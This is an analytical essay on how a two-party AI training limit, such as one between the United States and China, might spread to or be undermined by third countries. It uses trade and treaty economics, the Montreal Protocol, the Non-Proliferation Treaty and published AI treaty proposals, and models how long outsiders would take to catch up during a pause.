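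A limit on training affects outsiders more than any other commitment does. It may remove the most risk, and it gives strong laboratories elsewhere time to catch up. The MIRI team also worries that researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, because few people can advance the most capable models and even a handful would help a rival program. A country without strong laboratories gives up nothing by accepting the limit, but it may still object if it hoped to use the models the parties would have built. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with climate talks, where developing countries feared that emission limits would hold back their industries and governments accepted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

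Free riding on published safety research does no harm, but it is difficult to get someone to pay for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that safety research has high initial costs and that much of its benefit goes to others. It suggests requiring AI companies to buy insurance. If they bought it from a mutual insurer, which its customers own, every company would in effect have to contribute to joint safety research. A government can impose this requirement on companies under its own law but has less power over foreign ones.

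Some safety research also makes models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes models safer and more useful, so an outsider that copies it also gains on its competitors. The case for publishing safety research is strongest when the research adds little to capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares such research with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for the same customers.

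### What happened when Washington withheld access

In mid-June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from the American company Anthropic. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*. Two weeks later Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, as the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported.

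Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries should "build out and diversify", according to Gillies (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*. That same week, at a lunch with G7 leaders, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. By early July, European governments were demanding access to Mythos while building AI systems for their own defense, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*.

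Canada and the Europeans thus tried both to gain access and to depend less on the United States. Baldwin's domino theory predicts both reactions to a trade bloc, since excluded countries either join it or make agreements among themselves. The episode shows that access matters to outsiders, but not whether they would accept a safety commitment to get it, because Washington acted alone and asked for none. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that allies will not rely on American models if Washington cuts them off without warning. Access that can be withdrawn at any moment is worth less to outsiders, so they will offer less in return.

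### Can negotiators measure an AI concession?

When Arden cuts its bicycle duty by ten points on $10 million of imports, both sides can calculate the value to within a few percent. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would apply above a set amount of it. Inspectors could in principle check such a limit, but what each party gives up depends on what it would otherwise have trained, and there are no data on that. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same computing power, so a fixed limit restrains them less each year. A promise to test models is even harder to value, because testers can run every required test without trying hard to find anything.

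Arms control suggests that two parties can make an AI deal without agreeing on what each promise is worth. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* notes that under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could count the other's missiles, and they accepted unequal numbers. Finger's survey of trade delegations found that negotiators there were also less exact than the theory assumes. But a deal on such terms lacks the protection for third countries that Bagwell and Staiger describe, because that protection depends on concessions of exactly equal value.

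### Can a party take its concession back?

When one country reverses a tariff cut, its partner can do the same, and trade returns roughly to where it was. But a laboratory that stopped training for two years can't recover that time by restarting. A rival that cheated keeps the model it trained, and no one can take back a published method.

The MIRI draft tries to deal with this by making departure slow. A country that leaves must spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large clusters of AI chips and other assets it could use to build superintelligence, and the remaining members may still act against it if it then races ahead. These terms protect members but could also put off countries considering joining. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* describes the same tension for fines, which deter cheating but may discourage participation. Better detection deters cheating without discouraging participation,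 so countries that want a deal to spread would do better to invest in inspection than in heavier penalties.

Outsiders have promised nothing, so the parties can punish them only by withholding access, and some kinds of access are easier to withdraw than others. If a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can cut off access within a day. Chips already sold stay with the buyer, but the MIRI team points out that they wear out and become obsolete, so a ban on new sales gradually takes effect. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it, whatever the company that published it later decides.

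### Who has the most at stake?

Ludema and Mayda's squared-share result holds because an exporter's market share determines both its stake in the duty and its influence over it. In AI, a country's stake can far exceed its influence, because it may suffer badly from a disaster it could do almost nothing to prevent.

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI disaster is 10 in 1,000, and the deal between Arden and Belmark lowers it to 4 in 1,000. Corland has strong laboratories. Dunmere has none, but its hospitals and power grid are poorly protected.

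| | Corland | Dunmere |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Yearly gain from the deal without joining | $600 million | $1.8 billion |
| Further cut in the yearly risk if it joins | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly gain to itself from that further cut | $200 million | $30 million |

An exporter with three times Corland's market share would pay nine times as much as Corland for a tariff deal. Dunmere has three times as much to lose as Corland, but its own participation in an AI safety deal is worth only about a seventh as much to it as Corland's participation is to Corland.

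The GATT's principal supplier rule left out small exporters, which had little at stake. An AI version would therefore work differently, because it would bring together the countries with the most influence over the risk and could leave out those with the most to lose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the MIRI team's draft, which similarly gives the United States and China the first seats on the governing council and expects later seats to go to states with significant power or leverage over AI development. That may be the quickest way to reach an agreement, but the members would have little reason to consider Dunmere's losses when deciding how strict to be.

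Dunmere has a reason to pay others to hold back. If holding back costs Corland $500 million a year and brings it only $200 million in safety, Corland stays out. Corland's participation would be worth $600 million to Dunmere, so Dunmere could pay Corland $400 million and both would be better off. But a country like Dunmere may have no money to spare, and if there are several such countries, each may wait for another to pay.

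### Income or security?

The tariff models assume that governments want income. Real trade negotiators also cared about alliances, as the 1947 dispute over British preferences showed. But some governments fear that a rival will use AI to dominate them, which was not a concern with goods such as bicycles.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how supporters of racing see the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the most competent humans at every mental task. Two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. On this view, an outsider that races while two parties pause does far more harm than a free rider in trade, because it could leave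 the parties with nothing. They would probably abandon the pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture. They argue that racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, even for the winner, and that the winner may not be able to dominate the others anyway. If the added danger takes 2 points from each country whenever either one races, a country that races alone gets 2 points, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. Each country then wants to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will. If it expects the other to race, it will still race too, since it would get 0 points instead of losing 2.

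In that situation, an outsider has no reason to free ride, and evidence that the parties are keeping their word may persuade it more than a payment would. So whether a limit spreads or invites free riding depends partly on how dangerous outsiders believe AI to be. The parties can influence that belief by publishing their test results.

A country that is well ahead may also accept a limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning the race could gain from a treaty, under plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of catastrophe. If it still refused, the trailing state could offer it concessions.

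### Which cooperation is safe between rivals?

Governments that think in terms of security also worry about what they give away by cooperating. Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers of joint safety research: it may make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They judged four areas of work against this list and found two easier for rivals to cooperate on.

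Verification research and shared protocols are two of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification research develops ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Because the claim has already been made, confirming it need not reveal anything new, although inspectors in a data center might learn about its security. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a rival could use the same computers to build dangerous systems. Evaluations are also harder to cooperate on, since testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may involve secret knowledge.

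We infer that protocols are both the safest work for rivals to do together and the easiest to share with outsiders, because they contain few secrets. The parties have more reason to guard test results, so access to them could be a reward for joining, but the parties may also refuse to share them with a new member.

There is less agreement on whether states should bargain over safety at all. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements between the two countries are probably out of reach for now. Sheehan wants each country to make its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, and to share some methods. In Sheehan's view, a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Sheehan opposes loosening American controls on chip exports in return for more safety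 from China, arguing that a government that acts only to please another will do the work badly.

The MIRI team, which is concerned with outsiders more generally, would reward them for joining with supervised use of the members' computing clusters, and would give poorer countries technical help and cover part of their costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and face bans on their AI services. Each approach seems to suit a different commitment. Inspectors can count chips whatever the owner's motives, so a limit on training might hold even if a country accepted it for money. Sheehan's objection is stronger for testing, where the result depends on how hard people look for problems.

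### The MFN rule in writing about AI

Writers on AI governance have borrowed from many treaties but don't appear to have applied the most-favored-nation (MFN) rule to safety commitments. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) takes its lessons from security agreements. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, includes the WTO among its models but recommends only the WTO's dispute settlement system. The report mentions non-discrimination, reciprocity and tariff concessions in a footnote describing the GATT.

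Kushe and Mugdha want countries to develop AI rules through free trade agreements, "one bilateral agreement at a time", and later build a multilateral framework on them. They suggest, for example, that the parties guarantee each other non-discriminatory access to computing power and give notice before restricting chip exports. So far governments have done little of this. Kushe and Mugdha count 18 trade agreements with AI provisions, most of which only commit the parties to try, and cite a WTO estimate that only 2 percent of regional trade and digital economy agreements mention AI explicitly. They don't explain how terms agreed by two countries would reach a third. In trade, the most-favoured-nation rule extended such terms to other countries, but WTO law exempts free trade agreements from it, so an AI clause in one would spread only if other countries chose to copy it.

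## When would a third state join a two-party limit on AI?

A third state deciding whether to join an AI limit would face a choice much like one that economists have studied in climate treaties, where countries that don't cut their emissions still benefit when others do. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked how many countries would join a treaty if only self-interest kept them in it. Applying his answer to AI is an inference. The simplest form of his model leaves out a great deal, but it shows how large an inducement an outsider would need.

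### Three states and one limit

Suppose Arden, Belmark and Corland each decide whether to stop training the most dangerous kind of AI model. Each state that stops gives up 1 unit of value in sales and progress, but it also makes the world safer, which is worth 0.6 to each of the three. A state that stops alone therefore loses 0.4 overall. If Arden and Belmark both stop, each gets 1.2 from the added safety and gives up 1, for a gain of 0.2.

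Corland gets the same 1.2 and gives up nothing. If it joined, each state would get 1.8 and give up 1, leaving 0.8. Arden and Belmark would be much better off, but Corland would be 0.4 worse off.

The two-party limit is stable. If Belmark left, Arden would lose by keeping the limit alone and would leave too, so Belmark's payoff would fall from 0.2 to zero. But a third state would not join. Even if all three had signed, any one of them could raise its payoff from 0.8 to 1.2 by leaving, because the other two would still gain by keeping the limit.

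Corland already has the safety that Arden and Belmark provide, so that safety gives it no reason to join. Its own restraint would bring it a gain of only 0.6 and a loss of 1. It will join if the others can offer a reward worth more than 0.4 for joining, or impose a penalty worth more than 0.4 for staying out. The table shows each state's gain.

| | Corland stays out | Corland joins |
|---|---|---|
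| Arden and Belmark, each | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corland, with no penalty | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Corland, with a penalty of 0.5 for staying out | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The penalty also holds the larger group together, since any member that left would face it.

Barrett's main conclusion was that treaties of this kind attract many members only when there is little to gain from cooperation. The next table shows why, using ten identical states that each lose 1 by stopping. The more one state's restraint benefits the others, the fewer states are needed to make a treaty worthwhile, and the rest stay out.

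| Value of one state's restraint to each state | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain from that treaty | Total gain if all ten stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |

If AI follows this pattern, the United States and China would most easily agree on a limit by themselves when each country's restraint is very valuable. But most of the possible gain would then depend on other states joining, and those states would have no reason of their own to do so.

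### Unequal states, repeated choices and thresholds

Real states differ in what they would give up by joining. Suppose Dunmere has only small laboratories, so it would give up 0.05 and gain 0.01 in safety. It would need a reward for joining, or a penalty for staying out, of just over 0.04. Corland's laboratories are close behind the leaders', so it would give up 3 and gain 1 in safety, and would need a reward or penalty of more than 2. A penalty of 0.5 would bring in Dunmere but not Corland. Many states can therefore sign a treaty while the most important free rider stays out.

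How much a third state would give up by joining also depends on where the limit is set. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals to regulate AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, with thresholds that vary ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. A high threshold affects only the leading laboratories, so most states could accept it without giving anything up, but a low one would bind many more laboratories. The treaty drafted by the MIRI team would ban training above 10^24 operations. By the team's figures, that is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in January 2025.

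Governments also make this choice more than once. Suppose all three states stop, and they agree that the limit ends for everyone if anyone breaks it. If Corland cheats, it gets 1.2 for a year and nothing afterwards, instead of 0.8 every year. Complying is better for Corland if it values next year's gains at least a third as much as this year's. If the others need two years to discover the cheating, that threshold rises to about 58 percent. Quick detection therefore makes a limit easier to sustain, even among governments that do not look far ahead.

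But Arden and Belmark may not carry out the threat, because they still gain 0.2 each by continuing as a pair after Corland leaves. If they do continue, Corland gets 1.2 every year. Barrett also studied repeated choices and found that they did little to sustain large treaties, because countries could not convincingly promise to hurt themselves to punish someone else. Limits on AI may be even harder to maintain, since a state that trains ahead for one year could keep its lead after the others resume.

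The model also assumes that each state's restraint adds the same amount of safety. Suppose instead that stopping is worth nothing if only the other two states do it, because Corland would soon build the same AI model, but is worth 1.8 to each state if all three do. If the other two stop, Corland gets 0.8 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it has no reason to free ride. It still has a reason to hesitate, because it loses 1 if it stops and another state does not. Either all three stop or none does, and each needs assurance that the others will stop.

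But if Corland is so far behind that a halt by the other two states already provides all the available safety, joining leaves it worse off by 1 and makes nobody safer, so it would need a reward of more than 1 to join. The same country could move from one position to the other as its laboratories improve. MIRI's 2025 paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated that a US-China halt without global enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up. On that estimate, a third state might have little reason to join at the start and a much stronger one later, provided it shared the leaders' view of the danger.

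### Clubs, entry conditions and payments

The best-known proposal for a penalty is in *Climate Clubs* (2015), where the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries adopt a common minimum price on carbon emissions, for example $25 a ton, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it. In simulations with 15 countries and regions, no effective agreement was stable without a penalty. With tariffs of a few percent, a large club was stable at moderate carbon prices, but at $100 a ton even a 10 percent tariff was too weak to keep it stable.

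Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all imports from outsiders to a charge on the carbon in each product, which would be harder to calculate and would put less pressure on outsiders. An AI agreement could also put too little pressure on outsiders if its members blocked only imports of AI services. A country that exported few such services would lose little, however large its own AI projects were. A penalty on a wider range of trade would hurt more, but it would be harder to present as a safety measure.

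Members also have to consider what penalizing outsiders would cost them. A large importer can gain from a tariff, so a climate club's members may be willing to impose one, but refusing to sell chips costs the seller money. This suggests that threats to withhold exports are less believable than threats to tax imports, unless the members also have security reasons for withholding them.

A penalty often grows with the number of countries that impose it. In the earlier example of ten identical states, restraint is worth 0.6 to each. If each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.1, two members can impose a loss of only 0.2, so nobody joins them. With five members the loss is 0.5, and all the remaining states join. But if membership fell to four, members would start to leave until only two remained.

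A minimum-participation clause, like the one in the Information Technology Agreement, can get a treaty past the difficult stage. If the ten states agree that the limit binds nobody until five have joined, the early signers don't risk stopping alone. If restraint has an effect only when all three states take part, such a clause is all they need.

The minimum participation required for an agreement to take effect can also be set too high. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force because several of them have refused. An AI limit that required ratification by every state with a large data center would give each one the same veto.

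Members can also pay an outsider to join. Arden and Belmark each gain 0.6 when Corland joins, so they could each give it 0.25. Corland would then have 1.3, more than the 1.2 it gets outside, and Arden and Belmark would each have 0.55 instead of 0.2. But Arden would now do better to leave and collect 1.2 while the other two continued. Payments therefore work only if the paying states are firmly committed to staying. Payments also encourage outsiders to exaggerate their reluctance, and members must make them every year, whereas a penalty that works costs little because no state stays out and incurs it.

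For AI, the incentive to join could be access to technology rather than money. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes proposals to share AI resources and technology with states that are not among the leaders. It notes that leading states might like this too, since it could increase their share of the world market. That would make the offer easier to sustain than one that depended on their generosity.

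### The Montreal Protocol

The clearest case of a trade penalty helping a treaty spread is the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States and the European Community, which together made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), did much of the bargaining. In September 1987, 24 countries and the Community signed the protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It needed ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, and it entered into force in January 1989.

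Article 4 banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties from the start of 1990. Later rules extended the ban to exports and to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A manufacturer in a country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers as more countries joined. The parties could exempt a non-party that met the treaty's standards and reported its data, so a country could avoid the bans by adopting the same terms without joining.

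The treaty also offered rewards. Developing countries with low consumption could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still stayed out until the parties agreed in London in 1990 to create a fund that would cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the trade ban, because penalties, payments and cheaper substitutes all arrived within a few years of each other. Cutting CFCs also cost unusually little, and American officials had estimated that it would benefit the United States even if no other country did it, mainly by preventing skin cancer. An AI limit has no obvious equivalent of a substitute chemical. A state that gives up training a more capable model can still use existing ones, but it can't get the more capable model through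 a safer process.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is closer to a two-party deal that spread. On August 24, 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented separate but identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. Both drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two governments had not yet agreed on it.

The other states bargained before signing. In the months that followed, states without nuclear weapons won a binding promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and stronger language on access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, after the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. Its initial term was 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. It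 now has about 190 parties.

Most of those parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five states that had tested one before 1967, including the two that drafted the treaty, kept theirs. By analogy, the United States and China might offer others a treaty that let the two of them keep their most capable models and barred everyone else from building similar ones. A limit would then spread to other states, but it would differ from the one the two countries had accepted, and the NPT's history suggests that the other states would want something in return.

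The treaty penalized non-parties only weakly. Parties could sell nuclear material and equipment to a non-nuclear state only under inspection, but the rule covered the items sold and not the buyer's other facilities. A non-party could therefore run an inspected power plant on imported fuel and a weapons program elsewhere. Suppliers applied more pressure in individual cases. South Korea ratified in 1975, while the United States and Canada were pressing it over a secret weapons program and Canada would sell it a reactor only if it ratified.

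In 1992 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same year, more than two decades after it took effect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined and then withdrew. In 2008 the suppliers made an exception for India, largely at American urging, so India gained access to civilian nuclear trade without signing the treaty. Other holdouts can infer from such an exception that they may eventually get the benefits too.

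### How AI proposals would treat non-parties

Published proposals for AI treaties use most of these tools. They differ in who starts the agreement and in what outsiders would lose.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) developed a proposal to tie market access to AI safety standards. An international organization would certify countries whose laws met minimum standards and whose regulators could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and would not export chips or AI models to uncertified countries.

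The plan draws on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards but cannot punish countries that break them. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet the standards and can bar the airlines of countries that do not. China recognizes foreign flight crews' licenses only if they meet the same standards. No country has to join others in punishing a violator, because each protects its own airspace.

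Trager and colleagues would go further and make enforcement a condition of certification. If Dunmere were certified but kept buying AI products from uncertified Corland, it would lose its own certificate. Punishing a country that stays out would therefore be the default, and members would need political will to stop, whereas in most treaties they need it to start. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could also unravel quickly, because if a few key markets left, they might set off a cascade of departures, as in the ten-state example.

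A third state would probably need certification to buy chips, but certification might not be enough, because governments already restrict chip exports for other reasons. If Corland expected Washington to refuse it chips anyway, it would have less reason to join.

The MIRI draft starts with the United States and China and is much harsher on outsiders. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to everyone else. They would also need authorization to sell outsiders other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member states under monitoring, but the MIRI team suggests that members could end this too, along with access to AI models. The Montreal Protocol exempted countries that met its standards, but the MIRI draft's presumption against sales covers all non-parties because the team regards unmonitored chips as the danger.

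If an outsider appeared to be building superintelligence, members would first try measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft would let them sabotage the project, seize the chips or attack the data centers. Members agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but the target would not have signed and so would not be bound by that agreement. The threat also seems less believable against an outsider with nuclear weapons, such as France or India.

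The team expects nearly all states to join a coalition that includes both superpowers, partly because of the superpowers' influence and partly because other governments will come to share their fears. Influence fits the coalition model, but shared fear changes it, because a state that fears AI more gains more from its own restraint. The team also describes a gentler path, in which the United States and China would begin by telling each other about their data centers and most important AI systems. Other countries could use their reporting format as a template. Outsiders would give up little by taking this first step, so it might spread without any penalty.

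Outsiders may want a say in the treaty as well as access to chips. In the MIRI draft, only the two leaders would sit on the governing council at first. The council must agree unanimously to amend the treaty, and other treaty members can only recommend changes. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states one vote each on a 15-seat council. The two leaders could reserve votes for states that join, which would cost no money but would require them to give up some control.

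*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a conditional limit instead of a ban. Developers above a threshold would undergo audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. An outsider whose models passed would give up much less than under a ban. If Corland's loss from joining fell from 1 to 0.7 and its benefit stayed at 0.6, the reward it needed would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The paper also discusses attracting members through joint research, shared benefits and trade restrictions like those of Trager and colleagues. It suggests that similar restrictions by leading AI states such as the United States and China would give others a powerful incentive to sign.

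In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) want a coalition of democracies to open its markets only to AI that meets verifiable safety standards. For AI agents that act on a customer's behalf, they call for "digital border measures against uncertified agentic services". Such a coalition would presumably leave out China, so it would not extend a US-China limit, but it could follow from a deal between the United States and an ally.

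Catalini and colleagues would rely partly on cryptographic records that prove which version of a model a company ran and what the model did. This suggests that a careful company in Corland could qualify without Corland's government acting. Trager and colleagues would shut the same company out until Corland was certified, which would give the company a reason to lobby its government to join. Certifying services may therefore spread safety practices faster, but certifying countries puts more pressure on governments.

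| Proposal | Who would start it | What non-parties would lose | What joining would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A summit, or a smaller group of states | Sales of products that use AI, and purchases of chips and models | Market access and shared monitoring |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | The United States and China | Chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly rented computing and models | Supervised use of chips |
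| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | States with AI safety institutes would oversee it | Possibly trade in AI products | Possibly joint research and shared benefits |
| Catalini and colleagues | Democracies | Sales of uncertified AI agents | Access to the coalition's markets |

Evidence that such penalties work is suggestive at best. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance did better, as did those with enforcement provisions. But trade treaties are usually meant to increase trade, which governments and companies often want anyway, so their success does not prove that trade penalties would make countries accept a limit they dislike.

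### Where penalties could fail

Outsiders may respond by forming their own group, as Baldwin expects of countries that a trade bloc excludes. In the coalition model, a rival group that replaced half of what Corland lost would reduce a penalty of 0.5 to 0.25, and Corland would stay out. The rival group's members might also set looser standards to attract others. Trager and colleagues warn that a club of aligned countries could be quick to set up but would have less legitimacy elsewhere, so outsiders would be less inclined to follow its standards. A US-China agreement would have an advantage because outsiders would have no other AI power of that size to turn to.

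Trade law is another obstacle. A penalty on non-parties that belong to the WTO would break the most-favored-nation rule unless an exception applied. Nordhaus thought trade law would have to be amended to allow a climate club's tariffs. Trager and colleagues are more hopeful about AI. They cite the exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health and for essential security interests, and the WTO's preference for international standards, which their proposed organization would supply.

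A WTO panel would ask how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would work. Preventing a catastrophe would easily qualify as an important goal. It would be harder to show that a ban on uncertified AI contributes much to that goal, because this depends on how reliable the certification is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet give confident assurance that a system is safe.

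A WTO dispute over shrimp suggests that two states wanting to penalize outsiders over AI would also be on firmer ground if they had first offered them all fair terms of entry and recognized equivalent national laws. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not make their fishing boats protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way it applied the ban, partly because it had demanded essentially its own rules and had negotiated seriously with some exporters but not others. The United States then accepted programs that were comparably effective and offered talks more widely, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

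The security exception is also narrower than it sounds. It lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its security, but mainly in matters such as arms, nuclear materials, war or an international emergency. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian transit trade, a panel held that it could examine for itself whether an emergency existed. A peaceful country's decision not to sign an AI treaty might not qualify as one.

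Even a lawful penalty fails against a state that can supply itself. If Corland can make its own chips at an extra cost of 0.3, even the strictest chip ban can't make it lose more than that. The ban also gives Corland a reason to build the factories. Catalini and colleagues argue that export controls on computing power only delay the states they target, because algorithms keep improving and anyone can already use published models.

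Chip production is still concentrated enough for a ban to hurt. The MIRI team reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and that two or three companies dominate the memory they need. China has begun to build its own supply chain, but the team's proposal partly avoids that problem by making China a founding member.

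Most of the other key suppliers are in places that would start outside a US-China deal. Washington has claimed the right to control foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, but a ban would be much easier to enforce with the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Those three could therefore ask for a lot in return for joining, and the United States and China would probably have to win them over before threatening anyone else.

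## Can progress elsewhere undo a two-party limit on AI?

Suppose Arden and Belmark, the two leaders in AI, stop training more capable models, and Corland stays out despite the rewards and penalties they offer. At first, Arden and Belmark lose only some sales and progress. As Corland's laboratories get closer, the two leaders also risk losing their lead, and each begins to wonder whether the other is about to resume training. Whichever resumes last will be in the weaker position, so the limit can end well before Corland catches up.

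How long Corland takes to catch up depends on where its progress comes from. If it is 60 points behind on some scale of capability and gains 10 points a month, as the leaders did before they stopped, it would catch up in six months. But if only 2 of those 10 points come from its own research and the other 8 from learning the leaders' methods, its progress will slow as less remains to learn. It would gain 6 points a month when the gap has halved and little more than 2 at the end, so it would need about 12 months.

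Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the general formula for constant speeds:

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

Here G is the gap, a is what the outsider's own research adds each month, and d is the share of the remaining gap the outsider closes each month by learning from the leader. For Corland, G is 60, a is 2 and d is about 0.133.

The leaders can also slow down instead of stopping. If they kept gaining 3 points a month, the gap would shrink toward 7.5 points and never close. If they gained less than 2, Corland would eventually pass them through its own research. A limit that allows slow progress may therefore last longer than a complete halt, though the parties would have less time to react if Corland sped up.

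### Chips, algorithms, weights and people

Outsiders can improve their AI by getting more computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Unless the parties control where new chips go, some of this growth will reach outsiders during a pause.

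Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms make computing power about six times as effective each year. If that continued, a laboratory with a hundredth of a leader's computing power could match today's best training runs in about two and a half years without more chips. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

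But Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and developers need it to find better algorithms. If the leading labs stopped that research or kept the results secret, efficiency elsewhere would probably grow more slowly than sixfold a year.

Published model weights give outsiders a starting point. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. *How far behind are open models* estimates a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the October gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

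These figures describe China more than third countries, because most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. A US-China limit would bind those companies. If it also stopped them from publishing weights, outsiders would lose their main source of new free models but keep the ones they already had. On the day the limit began, Corland could download a model four to ten months behind the frontier even if it had never trained a good one itself, but it would still have to learn how to improve that model.

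Researchers and customers could also move. MIRI warns that laboratories in member states might secretly shift their research to countries outside the agreement. Its draft treaty would bar people and companies in member states from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere. It would also have members pay for former AI developers to move into safer work.

Customers may prefer a model that no foreign government can switch off. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that uncertain access to closed models may have raised the value of models people can run themselves. So far, the market leaders have kept most of the revenue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Customers would have less reason to stay with the market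 leaders if those firms' models stopped improving.

### How long can two countries keep a pause?

A pause can get harder to keep even if nobody outside it makes progress. Gan shows this with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research. Either could secretly restart, and the other would have to notice and respond before losing its position.

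A follower that restarted on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. Gan takes this figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that restarts later has more of it and catches up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it restarted after one year, and 5.7 months if it restarted after two.

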